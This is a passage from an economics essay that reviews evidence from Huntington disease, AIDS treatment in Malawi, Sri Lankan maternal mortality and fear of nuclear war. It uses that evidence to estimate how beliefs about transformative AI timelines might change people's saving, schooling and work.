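The main risk in this comparison is that COHORT may have attracted different kinds of carriers and non-carriers. People who volunteer to help study the disease after learning they are free of it may be unusually diligent. But the two groups were similar in age, sex, race and country, and about equally likely to have finished high school, which they did before the test. Among members of the same family, the gap was 34 points. The most persuasive check uses people who took the test between 35 and 45, when most had long since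 finished studying. If unusually diligent non-carriers were joining the study, they should appear in this group too, yet its gap in degrees was only 7 points, which chance could easily explain.

In a 2005 dissertation, Stoler compared people at risk of Huntington disease, with only 30 to 50 people for each outcome. Oster and colleagues found this earlier evidence consistent with their own, but thought the sample too small and too selective to support firm conclusions.

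People who take the test are unusual, however. Only 5 to 10% of those at risk take it before they have symptoms, and those who took it after 35 were already more likely to have a degree than people who never took it. Some also seem to have been more worried than most. In interviews reported in *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, nine people who had taken the test described treating ordinary slips, such as dropping their keys, as signs of the disease. People who want an answer this badly probably plan around it more than others would, so the 30-point gap is likely to overstate how much an average person would respond. For the same reason, people who seek out AI forecasts and discuss them online may change their plans much more than people who only tell a survey that they expect transformative AI soon.

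The gap is also larger than one would expect from lost earnings. By the working paper's figures, a bachelor's degree adds about $330,000 to the lifetime earnings of a 25-year-old without the mutation and about $267,000 to those of a carrier whose symptoms come late, both discounted at 3% a year. The degree is worth a fifth less to the carrier, yet carriers were only a little more than half as likely to finish one. For some students, the degree may have been barely worthwhile to begin with, so a modest loss was enough to put them off. Others may have been too shaken to study, or may have wanted to spend their healthy years on other things. If fear of AI works similarly, some students will leave university even though their own forecasts imply that the degree would pay off.

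### Degrees and training after the first symptoms

Most people at risk learn whether they carry the gene when symptoms first appear, which happens at different ages. Someone who falls ill at 20, unlike someone who falls ill at 40, knows before choosing whether to finish college. Oster and colleagues compared 74 people whose symptoms began between 17 and 24, 123 whose symptoms began between 25 and 30, and 1,670 who had none by 30.

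Each group fell behind in school at about the time its members got the news. People whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than people without symptoms by 30, and 33 points less likely to finish. Those whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 were just as likely to start, but 14 points less likely to finish. The groups had similar shares of men, white people and US residents. People with early symptoms were much younger when surveyed, because few people who fall ill at 20 live to be 60, so the researchers adjusted for age.

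A smaller survey of 235 people asked about job training. Those whose symptoms began between 20 and 30 were 27 percentage points less likely to have taken a course for promotion or advancement than those who still had no symptoms at 40. They were no less likely to have done other training, such as courses their employers required. This suggests that they had stopped investing in a career they did not expect to have, rather than simply dropped out of work.

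Carriers who learn their status from symptoms are also ill, and the illness itself might make it harder to finish a degree. The researchers found that scores on two tests of mental ability fell very little in the first years after symptoms began. But *Higher educational attainment in Huntington disease families* (Vazquez, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that cognitive and psychiatric symptoms can come one to two decades before the movement problems. In *Safer Attitude to Risky Decision-Making in Premanifest Huntington's Disease Subjects* (D'Aurizio, Migliore and colleagues, 2019), 30 carriers without a diagnosis of manifest disease took longer to make decisions in a dice game than 21 similar people without the mutation. Some carriers who took the genetic test at 22 may therefore already have been finding lectures a little harder. The check on people tested after 35 only partly addresses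 this concern, because those carriers had no symptoms before 45 and were probably less affected as students.

A parent's illness can also interrupt a child's schooling, because the child may become a carer or the family may lose its main income. Vazquez and colleagues studied 14,392 people with one affected parent. The odds of completing upper-secondary school were 2.35 times as high for those whose parent fell ill at 45 or later as for those whose parent fell ill before 25. People with early symptoms are more likely to have had a parent with early symptoms, because the length of the genetic fault, which affects when the disease begins, passes from parent to child. Some of the schooling gap between people with early and late symptoms may therefore have opened in childhood. This problem affects the comparison of test results much less, since carriers and non-carriers both grew up with an affected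 parent.

Some of the schooling gap in Huntington families may come from having a sick parent or from the disease's effects on the brain, and believing that transformative AI is near causes neither. The more of the gap these explain, the smaller the effect of a short horizon alone, and the smaller the effect we should expect from beliefs about AI.

### How strongly schooling follows healthy years

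Economists summarise such responses as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that goes with a 1% change in another. The 2012 working paper gives an elasticity of 0.41 for finishing college with respect to healthy life expectancy, based on age at first symptoms. So 10% fewer healthy years would reduce the share of people who finish college by about 4%, for example from 36% to 34.5%. The comparison of test results gives 0.89. For job training the elasticity is 1.41.

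The version of Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) published in the *American Economic Review* puts the elasticity for college attendance at around 1.0, close to the working paper's own result from the genetic tests. The earlier 0.4 was for completing a degree, so the published figure does not simply correct it. A range of 0.4 to 1.0 is a fair reading of the two versions together, with the lower end based on more people.

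Even the highest estimates of the effect of life expectancy leave most differences in schooling unexplained. The share of Americans with a college degree rose by 21.7 points between 1960 and 2010, but longer lives account for only half a point of that, according to the working paper. Depending on the starting year, they explain roughly 2 to 5% of the increase. Differences in life expectancy explain about 10% of the gaps in university enrolment between countries, or closer to 20% with the elasticity from the genetic tests. Family income, the supply of university places and graduate pay presumably matter far more. A student who expects AI to cut a few years off the end of a long career should therefore hardly change their schooling plans.

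Losing healthy years lowers college completion much more when only a few are left. The working paper's estimates imply that someone with ten healthy years left has about a 30% chance of finishing college, and that having 30 years instead raises this fairly little. Most of the drop happens below ten years, roughly where one would expect it if a degree takes five to seven years of work to pay for itself, as in the previous section. The match is loose because the estimates rest on a handful of groups.

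About 10% of the people with the earliest symptoms completed a degree, although they had almost no time left to earn from it. Nobody in the corresponding group took training for promotion. Students may enjoy college or value it for its own sake, while few people value professional training that way. This evidence suggests that a belief in imminent transformative AI would reduce enrolment in vocational courses and professional certificates before it reduces university enrolment.

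### Smoking, retirement and money

People who expect to die early also have less reason to look after their long-term health. According to the working paper, quitting cigarettes at 40 lowers the risk of an early death from smoking by about 7.5 percentage points for someone who would otherwise live to 70, but by less than one point for someone who would otherwise die at 50. Among people who had ever smoked and then took the genetic test, 62.5% of carriers still smoked, compared with 34.5% of non-carriers. Carriers who had symptoms by the age when cancer screening normally starts were about 15 percentage points less likely ever to have been screened. Among people who knew they were ill, screening did not fall as movement problems worsened within the mild range studied, so the gap may not be due to clumsiness and tremor making a colonoscopy difficult.

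A separate project called PHAROS followed 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined, and regularly asked them about events in their lives. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey report in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that those who became certain they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those certain they did not. They were also more likely to divorce, to report a pregnancy and to change how they spent their leisure, though the pregnancy result rests on very few cases.

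PHAROS provides little evidence on saving. Carriers reported far more major changes in their finances, a category that included borrowing, but the questionnaire did not record exactly what had changed. The evidence on insurance is better. *Genetic adverse selection* (2010) found that carriers were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance, which makes sense for people who expect a short working life followed by many years of disability and large bills.

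People who expect to outlive the patient may respond by working more. *Qualitative insights from partners of individuals with Huntington's disease* includes interviews with the partners of people with the mutation. A 32-year-old man had decided to work very hard so that the couple would be financially stable, and said he had put himself under great pressure. A 49-year-old woman had chosen a well-paid career that she could step back from if her husband fell ill. Their position resembles that of someone with the replacement belief, who expects to live on after an income disappears. The carriers who retire early are closer to someone who expects extinction. Two interviews can't establish a pattern, but they fit the theoretical prediction that the two beliefs have opposite effects on effort.

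### Most people at risk would rather not know

The test costs $200 to $300, perhaps twice that with counselling, and a carrier who knows the result can plan around it. But only about 7% of the people in PHAROS took it over ten years, and about 5% took it before they had any signs of the disease. "No one says costs are a problem," Oster told a conference (CNN 2016). People told her they did not want to know.

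Untested people also underestimated their risk. At each visit, an examiner looked for early signs of the disease and recorded how likely the disease seemed, without telling the participant. Participants rated their own chance of carrying the mutation from 0 to 100. As the signs grew from slight to unmistakable, the average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among untested people whom examiners were at least 99% sure had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% thought they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

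Untested people also acted as if their risk were even lower than they reported. They retired, divorced and rearranged their finances at about the same rates as people who knew they did not carry the mutation. If they had responded in proportion to risk, someone with a 50% chance of carrying it would have behaved about halfway between known carriers and known non-carriers. Even those whose signs implied a risk above 90% mostly behaved like non-carriers, although they retired somewhat more. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2016) later published a corrigendum to the study, which is a reason to trust the broad pattern more than any single figure.

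To explain this behavior, the researchers used a model called *optimal expectations*, which the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed in 2005. People in the model care about what happens to them, but also feel pleasure or dread in anticipating it. As long as they are uncertain, they can hold a happier belief than the evidence supports. But they must act on that belief, so they may make the wrong plans. A test lets them make the right plans but takes away the happier belief.

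Suppose a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1, a life with the disease and the right plans is worth 0, and the wrong plans lower either value by 0.5. Anticipating an outcome is worth 0.4 times as much as the outcome itself. A woman with a 50% risk who persuades herself that she is healthy, and plans accordingly, gets 0.4 from anticipation and an average of 0.25 later (half of 1, plus half of −0.5), for a total of 0.65. If she admitted the risk and made the same plans, she would get only 0.35. If she took the test, she would get 1.4 with good news and 0 with bad news, or 0.7 on average. The test would leave her only 0.05 better off, so a small inconvenience could put her off. If anticipation counted for 0.6 instead of 0.4, she would refuse the test even if it were free and took no time.

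In the same example, with anticipation at 0.4, she would keep planning as if she were healthy until her risk passed 80%. Until then, the value of the test would rise with her risk, from 0.05 at 50% to 0.075 at 75%. PHAROS participants were indeed more likely to take the test after their signs had worsened. This can happen without anyone deliberately choosing a belief, since a person can pay no attention to a twitching hand.

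Ordinary reluctance to spend time and money could explain why few people take the test, but not why those with obvious signs think they have an even chance of being healthy. It also can't explain why 75% of people in COHORT who noticed symptoms before being tested later took the test, when they could learn little from it. In an earlier draft, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) estimated that making the test completely free would raise uptake only from 5% to 10%.

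In the model, refusing the test is not a mistake, because the years of hope are worth having. But optimists may save too little for their illness and leave the government to pay for their care, as the National Bureau of Economic Research (2012) noted in its summary of the work.

### From a gene to a forecast

The strongest reason to expect a weaker response to transformative AI than among known carriers is that no test can establish when it will arrive or what it will do. People who think there is a 20% or even a 50% chance of extinction are like those at risk of carrying the gene who have not been tested, most of whom carried on as if nothing were wrong. A survey could therefore find that many people sincerely believe there is a real chance of catastrophe but have barely changed their pension contributions.

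Later theory suggests that people may prefer this kind of uncertainty. *Optimal revelation of life-changing information* (2018) argues that the best test for many patients would give precise good news but only vague bad news, so that a bad result leaves some hope. AI forecasts with a wide range of dates similarly leave some hope.

In PHAROS, the people who changed their lives were those who had become certain they carried the gene, through a test or symptoms. Few people are that sure about transformative AI, but someone like Ben, in the example of the two forecasts, who is almost certain it will arrive between 2030 and 2034, may act like a known carrier even though his evidence is far weaker than a genetic test. A 25-year-old carrier without symptoms can expect about 20 more healthy years, easily enough to recover the cost of a degree, while Ben's horizon is less than ten years. If he is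 a student, the Huntington evidence suggests he would respond more than the average carrier.

Optimal expectations also implies that people would favour some AI beliefs over others. Abundance is pleasant to believe in and permits more spending now, while extinction and replacement are both frightening. People who are unsure which outcome is coming may therefore drift towards abundance and save less, even though this is the most expensive mistake if their wages vanish instead, as the worked example in the previous section showed. Nobody has tested this with AI, and people in the Huntington studies had no equally pleasant reason to spend.

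Carriers also expect only their own death, not everyone's, and a fear of extinction should reduce saving by more than an equal fear of one's own death, as the previous section explained. Carriers have a further reason to save, because they expect years of disability before they die. Whether people fear extinction or only their own death matters less for schooling, because most of the financial return on a degree comes from the graduate's own working years.

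Carriers also make their plans among people whose own futures have not changed. Their employers still offer pensions, and their friends still finish degrees. Most people who expect transformative AI soon are now in the same position, which probably keeps them from changing their plans as much as they otherwise would. If the belief became common, this influence would weaken, and studies of individual families could not predict the result. The closest evidence comes from places where many people's prospects changed together, as when AIDS treatment reached rural Malawi.

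## What happens when a whole community expects to live longer or shorter lives?

In 2004 a newborn in Malawi could expect to live 47 years, and AIDS was the main cause of death among adults. People in the villages that economists later studied went to a median of three funerals a month. In 2006 interviewers asked them to divide ten beans between two plates to show how likely they thought they were to die within five years. The average answer was 39%, about four times the risk in mortality tables for people in their late thirties.

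A 39% risk over five years is equivalent to about 9% a year, which is higher than the 7% a year implied by a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. These villagers therefore had about as short a horizon as someone who seriously fears extinction from AI, although they expected only to die early themselves while others lived on. Over the next few years, free treatment lengthened that horizon for whole villages, including people who did not have the virus.

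### Treatment reaches rural Malawi

Antiretroviral drugs keep people with HIV alive and make them less likely to infect others. Malawi's government began to give them out free at nine clinics in June 2004, and almost 300 clinics offered them by the end of 2010. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* (Baranov and Kohler, 2018) uses surveys of 1,379 adults in three rural districts, who were followed through 2006, 2008 and 2010. At the start, most of them lived more than 25 km by road from the nearest clinic that had the drugs, which was too far for sick people to walk or cycle for refills. By 2008 the median distance was about 9 km, but some people lived within 3 km and others more than 12 km away.

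The researchers compared changes in behaviour among people near these clinics with changes among people further away. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the villages equally, such as a good harvest, and of any fixed difference between near and far villages. It gives a wrong answer if behaviour in the near villages would have changed faster anyway.

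These results compare people living about 3 km from treatment with people living about 9 km away. By 2010, the share with any savings had risen by 10 percentage points more among those living closer, or 14 points after adjusting for distance to roads, markets and schools. This was a large change, since only 22% had any savings in 2006. The total amount they saved rose by about 50% more. Parents living closer spent about $2.50 more per child on education every three months, compared with an average of about $3, and their children completed a third of a year more schooling.

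These effects are large for a difference of 6 km, so the checks on other explanations matter. Parents near the clinics did not spend more on children's clothes, which they probably would have done if they had simply become richer. Living near a clinic that did not offer the drugs made no difference to saving or to spending on children. Earnings did not rise, and households seem to have paid for some of the extra saving and spending on children by spending less on other things.

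The villagers' extra saving may have been for schooling rather than old age. Families who can't borrow may save up to pay for uniforms, books and the work a child would otherwise have done. Baranov and Kohler point out that, in theory, expecting to live longer may or may not raise saving, because people need more money for retirement but can also work for longer if they stay healthy. The survey counted cash, bank accounts and savings groups, but not land or livestock. A pension saver in a rich country who expects to live longer might therefore respond quite differently from the villagers.

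### People without HIV responded too

The drugs could have changed behaviour just by making sick people well. A father who returns to work can afford school costs, and his daughter no longer has to stay home to nurse him. The survey included HIV tests, so the researchers could look separately at people without the virus.

The share with savings rose more among HIV-negative adults (18 percentage points) than among everyone (14 points). The evidence on school spending is weaker, because the effect was about 30% smaller among HIV-negative adults and could be due to chance. The gain in schooling, however, comes entirely from the children of parents who had never tested positive. The researchers calculated that less than 5% of the people in the survey either qualified for the drugs or lived with an adult who did. The results hardly changed when they left out households with a recent death, a serious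 illness or a child from another family.

The HIV-negative villagers had changed their view of the risk they faced. Someone 3 km from a clinic came to expect about six more years of life than someone 9 km away. People became less afraid when treatment was within walking distance and they could see what it did for their neighbours. News that the drugs existed can't explain the difference, because 95% of the villagers had already heard of them in 2006.

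This account has some weaknesses. The survey did not ask about savings before 2006, so nobody can check directly whether saving was already growing faster near the clinics. Villagers near the clinics were more pessimistic at the start, and some of their fear might have faded without treatment, although the researchers adjusted for this. The timing is also a little awkward. Savings had risen by the 2008 survey, when the clinics had offered the drugs for seven months on average, but the combined measure of beliefs about death did not clearly improve until 2010. The researchers reply that one part of that measure, the perceived chance of surviving with HIV, had improved by 2008.

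The Malawi study is still the best evidence in this section that a shared change in expected lifespan changes long-term choices. Unlike Huntington carriers, most of the people in the study were healthy before and after the news, and they had not sought a test.

### Time in the fields

Baranov, Bennett and Kohler studied work in the same villages. In an early draft, *The Indirect Impact of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2012), they found that after the drugs arrived, people 3 km from a clinic estimated their own risk of death to be 9 percentage points lower. These people also spent 22% more time on their own plots and grew 31% more maize. In the version published in 2015, work time also rose among HIV-negative people with nobody sick to care for.

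People who expect to live longer have no obvious reason to grow more maize. Farmers plant it in November and harvest it in June or July, so even someone who feared dying within five years would expect to eat the crop. Those who came to expect longer lives may have grown more because they now wanted money for savings and school costs, and so valued each extra hour of work more. This matches the theoretical prediction that people who spend less today will accept more overtime.

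The other possible reason is that they felt better. Baranov and colleagues found less anxiety and depression near the clinics, and fewer people there said their state of mind limited what they got done. Because farmers there did not use more land, fertiliser or hired labour, the researchers thought in 2012 that better mental health was behind the larger harvest. By 2015, however, they wrote that they could not pinpoint the mechanism.

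Both explanations suggest that someone who expects extinction will work less, because the future matters less to them and dread makes it harder to concentrate. The explanations conflict for someone who expects replacement. Wanting to build up savings should make that person work more, but worry may make the extra hours less productive or prevent them.

Evidence from South Africa fits the finding on work. A blog post from the Center for Global Development, *HIV Treatment in Rural South Africa Increases Employment among HIV-Negative Neighbors*, reports that employment rose especially among women. The newest study of Malawi, *Averting Mortality, Enabling Mobility* (Wang, Baranov and colleagues, 2026), found that treatment led people of prime working age to work more, but their households' total work and earnings did not change. Some of these people, mainly men, moved away and sent money home.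 An increase in individual effort can therefore be missing from household totals, and a survey of only the people who stayed would miss part of the response.

### Leaving a field to rest

Farmers can also invest in their soil by leaving a field fallow. Weeds and shrubs grow there and restore its fertility, so the farmer gives up a harvest now for better harvests later. *Health Shocks and Natural Resource Management* (Graff Zivin, Damon and Thirumurthy, 2010) examines this choice in western Kenya, in households where somebody had started treatment for AIDS.

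In their model, treatment affects how much land a household leaves fallow in two ways. Patients who expect to live have more reason to look after the soil, which should increase fallow land. But they can also work again, so the household can farm more land, which should reduce it. In a large household with plenty of young adults, other people had been doing the sick person's work, so the recovery added little labour and the expectation of a longer life mattered more. The researchers found that these households did leave more land fallow after treatment, while smaller and older households left less.

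This is weaker evidence on beliefs than the Malawi study, because the patients actually recovered and the researchers had to infer the effect of the longer horizon by comparing large and small families. But it shows why a longer horizon may not increase investment when something else changes at the same time. Transformative AI would probably change wages, prices and the usefulness of particular skills as well as people's horizons.

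### Girls' schooling in Sri Lanka

Deaths in childbirth fell by about 70% in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953. In a 2009 article, the economists Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney used this decline to study how expecting a longer life affects schooling. School-age girls could now expect longer adult lives, but their health at school had not changed, and boys gained nothing directly. The economists could therefore compare girls' schooling with boys' in districts where maternal deaths had fallen a lot and in districts where they had fallen less.

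The decline raised the life expectancy of 15-year-old girls by 4.1%, their literacy by 2.5% and their years of education by 4.0%. Years of education therefore rose about 1% for each 1% rise in life expectancy, at the top of the 0.4% to 1.0% range from the Huntington studies. Each extra year of expected life added about 0.11 years of schooling.

Baranov and Kohler repeated this comparison of girls and boys in Malawi, where AIDS had cost women more years of life than men, partly because women tended to catch HIV younger. Removing deaths from AIDS would add 3.3 more years to women's lives than to men's, according to United Nations estimates. Near the clinics, older girls' schooling rose by 0.38 years more than older boys'. That is 0.12 years of schooling for each extra year of life, almost the same as in Sri Lanka. The close match is encouraging but probably owes a little to luck, because the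 Malawi estimate is imprecise and barely passes a loose test of statistical significance. They also cite a study of many countries by Casper Worm Hansen, which estimates 0.17 years of schooling for each extra year of life.

These figures may not extend to AI. If a belief removed 35 years from a student's expected working life, losing 0.11 years of schooling for each of those years would add up to almost four, about the length of a degree. Neither study saw a change anywhere near that large. Among Huntington carriers, the response was also not proportional to the years lost, since college completion fell mostly when people had fewer than ten healthy years left.

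### Did longer lives bring more work?

Hazan objected that longer lives could not explain the growth in schooling because lifetime working hours had not risen. Cervellati and Sunde replied that longer lives could increase schooling even without a rise in those hours.

An example helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose men work 3,000 hours a year from 20 to 60, and half of them die at a steady rate before 60. A 20-year-old can then expect about 90,000 hours of work. Later, the working year falls to 2,000 hours and only a fifth of the men die before 60, so a 20-year-old can expect about 72,000 hours, a fifth less. But a year of study now costs only 2,000 hours of pay instead of 3,000. Each hour of work given up for study used to be followed by 30 hours at the higher wage and is now followed by 36, so schooling has become a better investment even though people work less.

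The result would be different if men had cut their lifetime hours by retiring early. A year of study would cost as much as before, but they would have fewer years to earn it back, so Hazan's objection would be much stronger. Losing one's work to AI is far more like retiring early than like working a shorter week.

The Malawi and Sri Lanka studies avoid most of this dispute because AIDS and childbirth kill people after they finish school and before they retire. Many comparisons between countries rely on falls in infant deaths, which don't change how long a school-age child can expect to live. Baranov and Kohler call the findings of those comparisons mixed. The two local studies show that schooling can respond when adult mortality falls, but not how much of the long rise in schooling came from longer lives.

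### Do people misjudge their own lifespan?

Even without an epidemic or a fatal gene, people need some idea of how long they will live to plan for retirement. Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle argued in 2019 that Americans systematically misjudge this. In their surveys, young people underestimated their chances of survival and old people overestimated theirs. In a life-cycle model with these beliefs, the young saved over a quarter less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and retired people spent their savings more slowly. People's misjudgments were also correlated with how much they actually saved.

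If this is right, ordinary pessimism about survival already reduces saving, and a fear of AI could add to it. But researchers dispute whether the misjudgment is real. Péter Hudomiet, Michael Hurd and Susann Rohwedder argued in 2023 that it comes largely from how surveys ask the question. Interviewers usually ask people their chance of living to a particular age, with a lower age for younger people, and those who are unsure tend to answer near 50%. If a young person's true chance is 90% and an old person's is 30%, and each answers halfway between the true figure and 50%, they will say 70% and 40%. The young person looks pessimistic and the old one optimistic, even if neither is mistaken about how long people live.

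In *Longevity Beliefs and Retirement Planning*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people in northern Italy at what age they expected to die, instead of asking for percentages. The errors did not differ between young and old. This supports the criticism of percentage questions, but everyone in the sample was between 25 and 60, so the study can't test the claim that people over 60 are too optimistic. The correlation between beliefs and saving may still be real, but it can't show that the beliefs caused the saving. For example, people in poor health may both expect shorter lives and have less money to save.

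### Telling people how long they will live

The Italian study also included an information experiment. In February 2024, interviewers telephoned people and asked them to estimate the life expectancy of others of the same age and sex in the same area. The answers were 2.4 years too low on average, and about a third were more than five years too low. The interviewers then gave a random half of the sample the official figure, and asked everyone about their retirement plans and how long they expected to live.

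Hearing the official figure barely changed people's expectations or plans. Those who heard it expected to live 0.3 years longer than those who did not, a gap that chance could easily explain, and both groups planned to retire at around 66. Even people who had underestimated the figure, by eight years on average, did not raise their own expectations.

The team asked 262 academic experts to predict the result, and on average they wrongly expected people to raise their estimates of their own lifespans by about two years. The experts also predicted a correlation of 0.63 between how long people expect others to live and how long they expect to live themselves, but the actual correlation was 0.09. While 21% of respondents thought that people like them would die before 80 on average, only 1% expected to die that young themselves. Respondents seem to have thought about their own lifespans separately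 from other people's.

Because the belief did not change, we can't tell from the experiment whether a changed belief would have altered retirement plans. The experiment also measured only plans, not when people actually retired. In the life-cycle model that Curi and colleagues used, expecting to live one more year delays retirement by about five months. So even the two-year change that the experts predicted would have moved the planned retirement age by less than a year, which would have been hard to detect in a survey of 1,000 people.

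Two studies from Malawi show that beliefs and behaviour do not always change together. A 2024 study by Ciancio and colleagues, cited by the Italian researchers, found that information about death rates corrected people's beliefs about others' survival and changed their sexual behaviour, but did not change their expectations of their own survival. An earlier study by Rebecca Thornton, described by Baranov and Kohler, found that learning one's own HIV status changed beliefs only for a short time and had no detectable effect on saving, spending or work.

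Most people hear forecasts of transformative AI the way the Italians heard the official figure, as a statement about the world in general. A worker may accept that AI will replace most office jobs within ten years and still assume that her own job is safe. If people reason this way, persuading them that AI timelines are short would change their pension contributions little until they also believed that they were personally at risk.

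In the Italian researchers' model, where there is a state pension, people who underestimate how long they will live may lose less than people who overestimate it. The first group spend their savings too soon but still receive the pension, while the second die with money they could have spent. A state pension would similarly limit the loss for someone who stopped saving because of an extinction forecast that proved wrong. Nate Soares and other Americans who have stopped saving can usually count on some income from Social Security, though less than they earned at work.

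### Can we read good news backwards?

Most of the studies in this section measure how people respond when death becomes less likely, whereas someone who comes to expect extinction thinks death has become more likely. In the life-cycle model, small increases and decreases in the risk of death have equal and opposite effects, so if saving rises when the risk falls, it should fall by a similar amount when the risk rises.

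Evidence from Malawi gives some support to this reading because villagers there first expected very short lives and later came to expect longer ones. In 2006, while they still expected to die early, parents who put their chance of dying within five years at 39% still paid for their children's schooling, and about a fifth of adults had savings. The economist Jane Fortson reported in 2011 that, as the epidemic spread, schooling in sub-Saharan Africa had fallen further in places with more HIV. She could not separate the effect of fearing an early death from the epidemic's other damage as cleanly as the treatment studies could, since AIDS also made parents ill and orphaned children.

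Responses to good and bad news about life expectancy are likely to differ in size. Someone with no savings can't save less, so bad news would have had little effect on most of the Malawian villagers' bank balances. Workers in rich countries can cut their saving more easily, because they often have pension contributions that they could stop next month. Schooling is harder to reverse. A girl who leaves school at 14 because her parents expect the worst will seldom go back at 20 if they turn out to be wrong, while a girl who stays on for longer than she needed has lost only some time and money. For schooling, wrongly expecting a shorter life may therefore do more lasting harm than wrongly expecting a longer one.

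People may also resist bad news about themselves. In the Italian experiment, 160 people had overestimated the lifespan of people like them, by about six years on average. Those who then heard the official figure did not lower their expectations for their own lives. People who heard good news did not raise theirs either, so the experiment found no difference between responses to good and bad news. But almost everyone in it started out optimistic about their own life, while the villagers in Malawi started out afraid. An optimist can ignore a frightening forecast more easily than a frightened person can ignore a clinic full of neighbours who are getting better.

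That contrast is the main obstacle to applying the Malawi results to AI. The villagers responded to evidence they could see, and it became more convincing every year. A forecast of extinction offers no such evidence until it is too late to be useful, and each safe year may make the forecast less convincing. The fear of nuclear war is a closer match, because whole countries shared it and the disaster had not yet happened.

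## What did fear of nuclear war and predicted doomsdays do to people's plans?

Fear of nuclear war resembles belief in extinction more closely than the expectation of dying from Huntington disease or AIDS does, because a nuclear war could kill savers together with their children. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that having children can keep people saving when they fear only their own deaths, but not when they fear that everyone will die. Fear of nuclear war should therefore have reduced saving even among people who saved mainly for their children.

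### American saving and the Doomsday Clock

The economist Joel Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, proposed that fear of nuclear war had reduced saving in the United States. Pollsters had not asked the same question for long enough to give him a yearly measure of fear, so he used the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed since 1947. Its editors move the hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight for most of the 1950s, after both superpowers had developed the hydrogen bomb, and at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s.

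Slemrod compared the clock with the share of income that American households and companies saved each year from 1948 to 1979, adjusting for income, wealth and unemployment. Saving was about 0.17 percentage points lower for each minute closer to midnight. A move from twelve minutes to two therefore went with a fall of 1.7 points, which is large when the average saving rate was 10.2%. Saving was also lower when danger was greater on a five-year average of the clock, and on two measures that accounted for the growing number of Soviet missiles and bombers, because a war in 1979 would have killed far more people than one in 1950. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he found the same link with an index of press coverage of nuclear war. He did not regard the tests as conclusive.

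To see whether a fall of 1.7 points was believable, Slemrod calculated what a sensible saver would do. This saver lives for two periods of about thirty years each and earns most of their income in the first. The table shows how many percentage points their saving rate falls when they think nuclear war before the second period has become more likely. As before, θ measures how much a person dislikes uneven spending.

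| θ | Chance of war rises by 5 points | Rises by 10 points | Rises by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The estimate of 1.7 points is well within this range. It would not have required much fear, since a 10% chance of war over thirty years is a hazard rate of only about 0.35% a year.

The size is plausible, then, but the evidence for it is thin. The clock changed only eight times in the 32 years, so Slemrod had few changes in fear to study, and two slow-moving series can easily rise and fall together by chance. His measures also give different sizes for the effect. When the clock moved from nine minutes to four between 1979 and 1981, saving should have fallen by about 0.8 points going by the clock alone, but by 3.9 with Soviet weapons included. The number of weapons grew over the period, so the second measure may have picked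 up other changes over those decades.

### Fear that faded while the arsenals grew

Slemrod argued that a more sensitive measure of fear would probably show a larger effect, because the editors rarely moved the Doomsday Clock. That would be true only if the clock roughly followed public fear. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer gives reasons to doubt that it did.

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did, and the issue soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. The Student Peace Union, whose national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 came to one. The turning point was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons above ground.

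The weapons did not go away. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty, all underground, than in the five years before it, and later developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads. Boyer gives several reasons why people stopped worrying. The treaties looked like progress. Radioactive fallout no longer filled the news, and the missiles were out of sight. Government publicity about cheap nuclear power made the atom seem friendlier, while nuclear strategy became so technical that few citizens could follow it. He accepts that some of the relief was reasonable, because the superpowers were getting on better and seemed less likely to use their weapons.

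He is less satisfied with the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's popular explanation that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to face. Numbing might explain apathy at any one time, but it doesn't explain why Americans were alarmed in 1959 and indifferent in 1969.

This history casts doubt on Slemrod's result. The Doomsday Clock moved from twelve minutes before midnight to seven in 1968 and from twelve to nine in 1974. Saving fell after both moves, which contributes to the link he found. But according to Boyer, the public paid little attention to nuclear war at either time. If most people weren't worried, something else probably reduced their saving.

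Slemrod's view can still be defended, because people can think a war likely without calling it an urgent problem. In a December 1981 poll, 76% of Americans said war was likely within a few years, and some of them may have thought so throughout the quiet years. But a belief that people rarely think about probably has little effect on their plans. Most people at risk of Huntington disease carried on much as if they were healthy, even when they admitted they might not be.

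Concern about AI could fade in a similar way. Someone who cancels their pension contributions during a month of alarming headlines might start paying again a year later because the news has turned to other subjects, even though the danger is no smaller. Fear can also return. In November 2025, most Democrats and a third of Republicans told YouGov (2025) they thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war.

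### Frightened countries and frightened savers

Surveys avoid the problem with the clock because they ask people directly what they expect. In the 1980s Gallup asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared private saving in twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984 with the share of people in each country who put the chance at 50% or more.

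Countries where more people expected war saved less. After Slemrod adjusted for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked, a country where 10 more people in every 100 expected war saved 4.1 percentage points less of its income. The United States and Japan fit the pattern. In 1986, 49% of Americans saw at least an even chance of war, compared with 15% of Japanese, and Japan's saving rate in the early 1980s was about twice the American one. The journal version, Slemrod (1990), covers nineteen countries and reports the same 4.1-point difference.

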